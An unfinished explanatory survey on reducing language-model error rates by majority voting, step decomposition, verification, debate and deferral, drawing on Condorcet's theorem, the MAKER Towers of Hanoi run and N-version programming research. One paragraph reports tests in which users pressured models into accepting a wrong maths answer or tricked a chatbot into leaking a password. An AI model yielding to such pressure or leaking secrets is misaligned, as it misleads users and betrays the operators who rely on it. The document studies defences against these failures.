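# Can collaborating language models bring error rates close to zero in high-stakes reasoning?

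## What near-zero error means and how models are combined

Large language models are programs that generate text. Researchers run one model many times on the same question, or put the question to several different models, and combine the results in the hope that the joint answer will be wrong less often than a single one. An *agent* is a model call or model instance that does part of a task, and the *error rate* is the share of answers that are wrong.

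Near-zero error rates matter most in fields such as medicine, law and finance, where a wrong answer can hurt a patient or lose a client's money, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). Zellinger and Thomson write in *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) that many risk-sensitive fields expect error rates near 0%.

"Near zero" is only useful when stated as a number, and that number depends on the use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two targets from industries with a longer history of dangerous machinery: a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000 for the strictest class of industrial safety system, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The paper adds that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and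 fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable running alone.

A good benchmark score is a long way from those numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Vendrow and colleagues write that models typically start below 50% on a benchmark and climb to around 90–95%, at which point researchers call it saturated, blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to something harder. They removed or relabelled the faulty questions in fifteen such benchmarks. On most of them, more than half of the apparent failures did come from the questions or the answer key, but real failures remained. OpenAI's o1, the best model they tested in January 2025, still got 0.75% of the cleaned questions wrong on average, or about 1 in 130, on material such as school arithmetic and short reading passages. Models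 have improved a great deal since, but a model with a tenth of o1's error rate would still be wrong 75 times as often as one that gets 1 in 100,000 questions wrong.

### Errors per step, per question and per task

An error rate means little without a unit, such as a step, a question or a whole task. Suppose a hospital uses agents to work out drug doses. A child weighs 44 pounds, and the prescription calls for 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The agent has to find the weight in the chart, convert it to 20 kilograms and multiply by 10 to get 200 milligrams. This question takes three steps, and the ward's task for the day might be 300 such questions.

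If the agent gets 1 step in 1,000 wrong, it gets about 3 doses in 1,000 wrong, and the ward gets through a whole day without a wrong dose only 41% of the time.

If each step fails with probability *e* and nothing later repairs the failure, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At 1 error in 1,000 steps, a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step task almost never. To finish 1,000 steps with 99% probability, an agent needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 steps or lower.

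Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use the same product of probabilities to explain why benchmark scores mislead about long tasks. An agent with a 1% error rate per step should fail after about 100 steps, even though people might consider a benchmark solved at 99%. They concede that many large real-world tasks may tolerate a handful of errors. The formula is a worst case because it counts any error as a failure, so it fits the dose better than it fits a report with a typo.

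### Random slips and systematic mistakes

Whether a second try helps depends on why the answer was wrong. An agent that multiplies 20 by 10 and gets 2,000 has probably made a random slip and will probably get 200 on another try. An agent that misreads the 44 as kilograms gets 440 milligrams. If the chart's layout or something in the model's training causes that misreading, the mistake is systematic, and asking the same model again will produce 440 every time.

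Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick a particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to switch between options. They report that trying again often fixes a failure, and that variance makes up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasons. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) raises a problem with the measure. Whenever a model's most common answer is right, practically all of its error on that question counts as variance, even if the model very rarely gives a different answer. A high variance share is therefore poor evidence that a model is erratic. The flaw matters less for anyone who plans to take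 a vote, because a vote's success also depends on whether the most common answer is right.

Both kinds of error are easy to find. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another run. Vendrow and colleagues found a more consistent error in three models, which named the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. In a test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times on each of 30 items, so voting among its answers could not have changed any decision.

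Most errors lie somewhere in between. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures where with the *collision index*, the probability that two answers drawn at random from all of a model's wrong answers to one question match. If four wrong doses come out as 440, 440, 440 and 20, the index is one half. A vote can discard wrong answers when the index is low, because they differ from one another, but they can win the vote when it is high.

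Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models, which let users turn step-by-step reasoning on or off without changing the model itself. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. It also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The errors that remain with reasoning on are fewer but harder to correct by majority vote.

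### Four ways of combining models

Suppose the hospital now puts the dose question to five agents, and they return 200, 200, 440, 200 and 20 milligrams.

The hospital can combine the answers by **majority vote**, taking the one that most agents gave, which is 200. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for samples from a single model. The model writes out its reasoning many times for the same question, and only the final answers are counted. In the paper's example, two chains of reasoning reach $18 by different routes and a third makes a mistake and gets a different answer, so $18 wins. The method assumes that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different ones. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics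 problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, which was a large gain in 2022 but still left about a quarter of the answers wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters.

**Checking.** The hospital can test the five answers instead of counting them. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether a proposed answer is correct, such as a test, a proof checker, a model or a person. Here it might be a program that stores the largest safe dose for a child of this weight. It would reject 440 but accept 20, which is wrong but well under the maximum. Approval of a wrong answer is a *false acceptance*. Checking can succeed where voting fails, because one right answer among five is enough if the verifier can recognise it. But a good verifier can also require extra training, which voting does not. One of the earlier GSM8K results that Wang and colleagues compared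 against, 55%, came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model of the same size trained just to judge its answers.

In **debate**, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. The agent that answered 440 sees that another agent converted pounds to kilograms, and corrects its answer. Debate can also introduce errors. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which a simulated consensus among peers led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone. The models made fewer of these errors when one peer argued for the right answer.

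**Deferring.** The hospital treats the disagreement as a warning and sends the question to a pharmacist. *Deferral* means passing a question to a person or another system instead of answering it. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system still answers itself. Zellinger and Thomson deferred the questions on which a model had reasoned longest. On hard mathematics problems, this cut one model's error rate from 3% to about 1% at 92.5% coverage. They counted only the questions the model kept, and assumed that the human expert is always right.

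A system can mix all of these and apply them to whole answers or single steps. *Decomposition* means cutting a task into small steps and solving and checking them one by one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting is much older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how the size of a jury affects its chance of reaching the right verdict. Let *n* voters, an odd number, choose between two answers, and let each be right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

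$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

where each term is the probability that exactly *k* of the voters are right. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the two conditions. Each voter must be better than chance, with the same *p* above one half. And the voters must be independent, so that one voter's being wrong reveals nothing about whether another is wrong. Under both conditions, *P*ₙ rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1.

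The accuracy of a majority vote rises quickly as agents are added, provided their errors are independent. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong when all three err (0.1³ = 0.001) or exactly two do (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027), for a total of 2.8%. With nine agents, at least five must err on the same question, which happens about 0.09% of the time. With nineteen, the vote would be wrong less than once in 100,000 questions.

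| Voters | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 40% of the time | Each wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 19 | 0.0004% | 18.6% | 81.4% |

The last column is the theorem in reverse. If voters are worse than chance, a bigger panel is more reliably wrong. (With more than two possible answers the picture is a little kinder, since wrong votes may scatter and the right answer can win with less than half.)

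Independence is the harder condition to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even voters who never communicate may not be independent, because those who share evidence or habits of thought will tend to err together. Agents read the same prompt, including the same misprint in the chart, and their developers trained them on overlapping text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested many models and found that those that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Errors that fall on the same questions more often than they would if they were independent are called *correlated errors*.

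Sasahara and colleagues note that repeated samples from one model on a fixed question, under fixed settings, can be strictly independent. But the other condition fails on questions that the model gets wrong more than half the time, and there each further sample makes a wrong majority more likely. The encyclopedia entry describes the same problem for human juries. If everything the voters share is held fixed, their votes become independent, but some of what they share will be misleading, and in those cases most voters are wrong.

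An average error rate does not determine how accurate a vote will be. If an agent has a 10% chance of error on every question, taking the majority of nine votes lowers the error rate to 0.09%. If it is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the tenth, the error rate stays at 10% however many votes are taken. Sasahara and colleagues calculate a less extreme case with 14 advisers who are right 70% of the time on average. If every question is equally hard, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the advisers are right 89% of the time on half the questions and 51% of the time on the other half, the majority is right only 76% of the time.

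Real models are nearer to the uneven case. On the 500 mathematics problems, Althoubi found that a vote over eight samples produced about a quarter fewer errors than a single sample. The reasoning models got roughly 4–5% of single samples wrong. If the questions had been equally hard and the errors independent, voting would have removed more than 99% of those models' errors.

### Five views

Researchers disagree about what to do with this gap. The strongest supporters of voting think it is enough if a system votes on very small steps instead of whole answers, and they cite a run of more than a million steps without an error. Their critics argue that agents share some mistakes, so any vote has an *error floor*, a rate below which adding agents can't reduce errors. Supporters of verification think a system should check answers instead of counting them. Supporters of debate think agents find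 mistakes by reading and criticising one another's reasoning. Supporters of deferral think a system can reach near-zero error only on the questions it chooses to answer, so it must decline the rest.

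## The view that voting on small steps is enough

Supporters of this view think a system can reach near-zero error without a more accurate model. The system has to split its task into very small steps, have several agents answer each one, and choose an answer by vote before starting the next step, so that errors don't spread.

The idea is older than language models. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. Such a machine runs several copies of every operation, and a majority vote among them corrects stray errors after each stage. The method works only if the parts fail rarely enough.

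Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that a similar threshold applies to problem-solvers of any kind, human or machine. For voting, this is the threshold in Condorcet's theorem, which supporters of this view apply to every step instead of to the final answer.

### How MAKER works

The main evidence for this view is MAKER, a system that Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin presented in November 2025. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests they cite, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and then their success rate fell to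 zero.

MAKER gives each agent a single move to work out. The agent receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and returns its own move and the resulting position. It doesn't receive the earlier history, which could distract it.

The system asks agents for the same move until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. If *k* is three and five agents answer the hospital's dose question with 200, 200, 440, 200 and 20, then 200 leads by only two votes, so a sixth agent gets the question. If it also answers 200, the vote ends. An easy step takes three calls, and the system makes more only when agents disagree.

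MAKER discards a reply without counting it if it is too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues noticed in early experiments that a confused agent tends to ramble, and that a badly formatted answer often follows from bad reasoning. In one printed reply, the agent makes an early mistake about which disks it can move, repeatedly contradicts itself, and hits the limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before finishing its answer. Many systems would try to repair a misformatted answer, but MAKER asks again because such a small step takes little computation.

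### How many votes a step needs

Let *p* be the probability that one reply is right, and suppose that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for a vote. If the replies are independent, the right answer wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong swapped, that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image. The right answer is therefore that many times as likely to win as the wrong one.

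A task of *s* steps succeeds with probability *P*ˢ. For a target probability *t*, the smallest margin that is large enough is

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the 20-disk puzzle and a 95% chance of finishing without an error, the formulas give these numbers:

| Each reply is right | Smallest margin *k* | Average votes per step | Chance of an error-free run |
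|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 97.6% |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 95.9% |

The success rate is very sensitive to the margin. With a margin of two instead of three, agents that are right 99.9% of the time would finish only 35% of runs without an error.

Raising the required margin by one vote divides a step's error rate by about *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that a reply is right. When *p* is 99%, the error rate falls by a factor of 99. The margin therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*. A task of a million steps needs a margin of four, and a billion steps would need six. The total number of calls grows as *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

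This works because each agent handles one step. Suppose instead that each agent handles *m* steps and the system votes on whole sequences. An agent that is right on 99% of steps gets 100 steps in a row right 37% of the time, but 1,000 in a row only once in about 23,000 tries. Wrong sequences differ from one another in countless ways, so hardly any two replies match and the vote drags on. Meyerson and colleagues put the expected cost of the whole task at roughly

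$$\frac{c\,s\,k_{\min}}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}$$

where *c* is the cost of one step. Because *p* is below one, the term *p*ᵐ⁻¹ shrinks exponentially as *m* grows, and the cost rises exponentially. With one step per agent, the term equals one and has no effect.

### A million moves without an error

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models got single moves wrong on a random sample of steps. The error rates stayed about the same as they added disks, and small models without special training in reasoning did about as well as reasoning models. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which made more errors than o3-mini but had a much lower expected cost. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 moves, and the formula gave a margin of three. (Any error rate between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270 would have given the same margin.)

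The system limited each reply to 750 tokens. It used a temperature of 0 for the first vote on each step, which makes the model give its most likely reply, and 0.1 for later votes, which adds a little variation. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only the first three rounds of votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially from round to round.

A single run can't show how often the system would fail, but agents that err once in 1,000 moves would have had almost no chance of getting this far without correction.

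The formula assumes independent errors, and the evidence on this is mixed. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. They took this as a sign that the errors were sufficiently independent. But at about 1 error in 1,000 steps, each run would contain only about ten errors. Even if one error in ten were certain to recur, two such runs would show no overlap about a third of the time.

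The full run was a better test because it had a hundred times as many steps. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues allowed long replies and repaired misformatted ones, but it fell when they discarded those replies instead. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, since few replies were overlong. It mainly removed some of the errors that occurred twice on the same step.

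Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but many agents read one list backwards and thought disk 14 was at the top of its peg when it was at the bottom. They then moved disk 13 onto it. Some wrote disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer won, and Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards to confirm that its lead kept growing. But they found no apparent reason why a few steps were so much harder than the others.

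### Redundancy when answers don't match exactly

Exact matching works for a disk move but not for a paragraph, since two good paragraphs are rarely identical. Agents can instead vote on whether a single answer is acceptable. Watts and Sokol use this approach in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One agent writes a reply and *n* others judge it. If fewer than *k* approve, the system starts again with a new reply.

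They prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, provided that at least one good reply is more likely to be approved than every bad one. They tried the method on two tasks on which older OpenAI models often failed. In one, a user pressed the model to accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and it gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. In the other, a customer tried to trick a chatbot into revealing a password and succeeded 22% of the time. By their more careful estimate, each tenfold reduction in failures costs about 10 times as much as one unchecked reply in the mathematics task and 13 times as much in the password task. They therefore calculate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 and 160 times as much, respectively, as having no checks.

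Their measured results were much more modest. With six judges and four approvals required, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted replies were wrong in the mathematics task, and 3.2% leaked the password in the other. They picked these settings so that failures would be frequent enough to count, and their estimates came fairly close to the measured rates. But the one-in-a-trillion figure is an extrapolation from at most 100 sample replies, and it would fail if the judges preferred even one bad reply to every good one. Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can rule this out when the number of possible replies is so large.

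Repetition also has different effects depending on what the system does with the repeats. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that retries each step until a result passes a check, keeps that result and moves on. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't make the accepted results any more accurate. If 1 accepted result in 1,000 is wrong with two tries allowed, 1 in 1,000 is still wrong with twenty. To guarantee success with probability 1 − δ over *N* steps when later steps can't repair an error, the error rate among accepted results has to stay below

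$$1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}$$

To have a 95% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, a system can have an error rate of at most about 1 in 1,950 per step. For a million steps, the limit is about 1 in 20 million. Voting on independent replies until one answer leads by a set margin can reach such rates, while a system that keeps the first approved reply needs a better check.

Other tasks consist of claims that support one another, such as the steps of a proof. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) study these tasks with density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes that calculates what fraction of the claims remains unsettled after each round of messages. In their model, an agent may decline to judge its claim, a check may time out, or a message may go missing. Working checks can settle some of the claims left open. If a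 check finds a flaw in a group of three proof steps and two of them are known to be sound, the third must contain the flaw. If only one is known to be sound, the flaw could be in either of the others.

They find a threshold for this kind of recovery, which depends separately on how often agents, checks and messages fail. They also show that small groups of claims can stay stuck because each depends on another in the group. Running more rounds doesn't help unless the designer adds checks that link the group to other claims. But their theory assumes that whatever an agent reports is correct, so it covers missing reports but not confident errors, which are the more common problem in high-stakes work.

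### Steps that most agents get wrong

Like Condorcet's theorem, the formula for *P* implies that more voting lowers accuracy when *p* is below one half. If a reply to some step is right only 40% of the time and the wrong replies agree, a margin of three picks the right answer 23% of the time and a margin of eight only 4% of the time. Even at *p* = 0.6, a margin of three gets the step right only 77% of the time, so one such step among a million easy ones limits the chance of an error-free run to 77%. The average error rate across steps would hardly change, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

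Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. They supplied the strategy, gave each agent one move, and used voting with a margin of three. With 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs. With 12 a side, which takes 168 moves, it solved the puzzle in only 16%, although a weaker model had used voting to complete a million moves of a different puzzle.

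The two puzzles differ in how the errors are spread across moves. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any one move was at most about 8%. In Checkers Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time, so extra votes on those moves made the wrong answer more likely to win. The typical mistake was in copying the board. When a piece joined a long row of identical pieces, the model wrote the row one piece too short.

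Pushkin and Abbé let agents look ahead, a remedy that gives their paper its name. If single-move replies to a step disagree, the system asks agents to write out the next eight moves, with some agents starting one move earlier, and then votes on the disputed step using these longer replies. A move that is hard to get right in isolation is often easier when an agent reaches it from an earlier position. With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of runs with 12 pieces a side and 76% with 13, using more than four times as many tokens as plain voting. These results go against the rule that smaller steps are always better, because the agents needed some context to correct themselves.

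Their experiment didn't fully test MAKER because it left out the filter for bad replies. In the Towers of Hanoi, MAKER rejects any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. A similar rule for Checkers Jumping would reject every board with a missing piece, and those boards were the main source of wrong votes on the hardest steps. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might prevent the mistake, but they didn't try it. A supporter of voting could fairly say that they had found a badly designed step. But somebody has to notice the bad step first, and a filter of this kind can't catch a wrong answer that looks normal, such as 440 milligrams.

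Meyerson and colleagues accept that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. They propose rewording the prompt between votes, or using a mixture of models, so that the wording of one prompt doesn't mislead every agent in the same way. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which is some evidence that a mixture would help.

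### When the plan is wrong

Towers of Hanoi is an unusually convenient task. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent should move the smallest disk clockwise by one peg. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A program of a few lines can follow the same rule perfectly and costs almost nothing to run.

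They reply that they wanted to test whether agents can carry out a plan over a very long task, not to solve the puzzle. Supplying the plan separates that ability from the ability to come up with one. They add that models most often propose the same strategy when not given one.

This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it leaves open where the method would be useful. If a rule is clear enough for several agents to give identical answers a million times, someone can often turn it into a program. MAKER would be worth its cost on steps that are easy for a language model and hard to program, such as finding a child's weight in a doctor's handwritten notes, but the puzzle has no such steps.

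Voting on steps also doesn't correct a bad plan. The rule in the prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 19 disks, agents that followed it perfectly would make 524,287 legal moves and build the tower on the wrong peg, and every vote could be unanimous. Or suppose the hospital's prescription means 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, split into two doses, and the plan treats the daily amount as a single dose. The agents would all agree on 200 milligrams when each dose should be 100.

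Meyerson and colleagues hope to solve this by having agents vote on the plan as well. They tested the idea on multiplying large numbers, which is hard for language models without a calculator. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and recombine the results, and others voted on the proposals. The agents kept splitting to a fixed depth, solved the small problems, and voted on each answer as they recombined the results. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini agents solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

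This is closer to real work than the puzzle, because nobody told the agents how to divide up each problem. But an error rate of 1 in 20 is still far from zero. Mathematicians can also determine exactly whether a way of splitting a multiplication is valid, whereas experts in medicine or law may disagree about the right plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that planning steps may involve uncertainty that voting cannot remove.

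### Which tasks can be cut into small steps

Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps. In later experiments, much of the difficulty lay in what one agent passed to the next.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy 21 open models lost on mathematics problems when the work was split into a fixed series of stages, each handled by one call. In one version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the other, it also received the original problem. Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15% of the problems in the first version, 55.5% in the second, and 79.5% when it answered in a single call.

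Much of the loss came from instructions to list the quantities in the problem, which let a stage leave out how they were related. In a three-stage version, also asking for "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7. Voting could not have made up for the missing information, because if a message leaves out that one number is twice another, every agent that reads it lacks that fact.

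In the Towers of Hanoi, the handoff loses nothing, because the next agent needs only the positions of the disks. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, show how much the result depends on this lossless handoff. In their model, a million-step task succeeds only if the vote's error rate and the loss at each handoff are both around one in a million or lower. If one handoff in 100,000 caused a failure, a million-step run would almost never succeed, however good the voting was.

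When handoffs do lose something, one step per agent may be too few. Anchan and Sen weigh the loss at a handoff, *h*, against the burden of a growing history, *g*, which is how much each step an agent has already done adds to its chance of failing on the next one. Without voting, and for a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

If each handoff lowers reliability by 2 percentage points and each step an agent has already taken adds 0.2 points to its risk of error, the agent should handle four or five steps before passing the work on.

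One experiment tested the idea on a task that looks more like office work, keeping the running balance of a ledger. Some entries cancelled earlier ones but identified them only by number, so an agent needed to know the earlier amounts. A chain of agents, each of which handled five entries and left a note for the next, beat a single agent on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 entries. Splitting a task can therefore help even when the handoff isn't perfect, although this experiment involved one small model and no voting.

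How well the task is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that used investors' transactions buried in long tables of prices. When an expert divided the work so that separate agents handled each investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57% to 96.5%. Systems that organised the agents automatically gained at most 6.6 percentage points. The same expert design raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1% to 22.6%, which Anchan and Sen attribute to weak models failing even on the small pieces.

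*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) compares ways of dividing a tax decision among agents. VAT is a sales tax, and the agents had to classify the goods, decide which country's rules applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the seller or the buyer should account for the tax. On 40 invented cases, one agent doing all five tasks was right 72% of the time, and five agents with one task each were right 77% of the time. The two arrangements in between reached 83%, which still left about one case in six wrong. The five-agent arrangement failed most often at the last decision, which depends on all the others. Its disadvantage against the middle arrangements was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance, so the result is only tentative evidence that the work can be divided too finely.

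Santos also inserted a single false record into the work. The record was correctly formatted, so it would have passed a filter like MAKER's, which discards overlong or misformatted replies. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most where the work was divided most finely.

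## The view that shared mistakes limit any vote

A false record misleads every agent that reads it, so a panel of agents can be unanimous and wrong. Critics of voting think shared mistakes like this keep the error rate of any vote above some minimum, however many agents take part. Much of their case comes from software engineering, where people tried voting among programs long before language models existed.

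### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the output that most of them give. The failure rate should be very low if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system and were told not to discuss it with one another. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor by checking fifteen conditions on radar points, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their outputs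 with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent. At least three failed together in 704 cases, compared with fewer than one expected, and eight failed together in two cases.

Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. The shared faults appeared at both universities, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the instructions had caused them. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.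 They add that their result means N-version programming is less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three, but that last figure would have been below one if the failures had been independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortfall on 224 programming problems, where votes among five versions achieved 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed.

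### Why separate work doesn't make errors independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. For each possible input, let θ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it, so that θ measures the input's difficulty. The average of θ over all inputs is *q*, the error rate of a program picked at random. Two programs picked at random both fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaged over inputs, this gives

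$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = q^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

If the two programs failed independently, both would fail on a randomly chosen input with probability *q*². The actual probability is *q*² plus the variance of difficulty across inputs, so the programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

The same formula applies to agents answering questions. Suppose agents fail half the time on 2% of questions and never fail on the rest. Each agent's error rate is then 1%, so if their errors were independent, two agents would both be wrong on 1 question in 10,000. But they are both wrong a quarter of the time on the hard questions, and a quarter of 2% is 0.5%, or 1 question in 200. They fail together 50 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, although neither influences the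 other.

Assuming that programs fail independently can make a system look far safer than it is. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on about 1 input in 5,000, and even on the hardest inputs only 10% of programs fail. If the failures were independent, a vote among five versions would fail on less than one in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen versions to reach that rate.

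### The effective number of votes

The variance of difficulty also determines the correlation between two agents' errors:

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}{q(1-q)}$$

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. In the example with 2% hard questions, it is 0.49.

Now let *n* agents answer each question. The share of wrong votes varies from one question to the next, and its variance is

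$$\frac{q(1-q)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

For *m* independent agents with the same error rate, the variance would be *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This *m* is the effective number of votes, and it approaches a ceiling of 1/*r* as *n* grows. In Aksu's example, with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten independent ones. Real panels can do much worse. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.2 effective votes for nine model judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026) reports 2.6 for 21 combinations of model and prompt.

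These figures measure how steady a panel's vote share is, not its error rate. Putting *n* = 2 into Condorcet's formula therefore doesn't give the error rate of a panel worth two votes. Two panels with the same correlation can have very different error rates, depending on which questions produce the shared mistakes. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the problem.

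### The error floor of an infinite majority

Calculating a floor on the error rate requires assuming how difficulty is distributed across questions. A common choice is the one-factor Gaussian model, which banks use to estimate how many borrowers will default together. Li and Hai (2026) apply it to panels of models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*.

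In this model, each question has a hidden difficulty *W* that is the same for every agent, and each agent *i* also has its own luck, ε*ᵢ*. Both come from a standard bell curve. The agent's combined score is

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the shared part. Let *p* be the agent's accuracy, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of the bell curve that lies below *x*. The agent is wrong when its score is above Φ⁻¹(*p*), a cutoff that gives it an error rate of exactly 1 − *p*.

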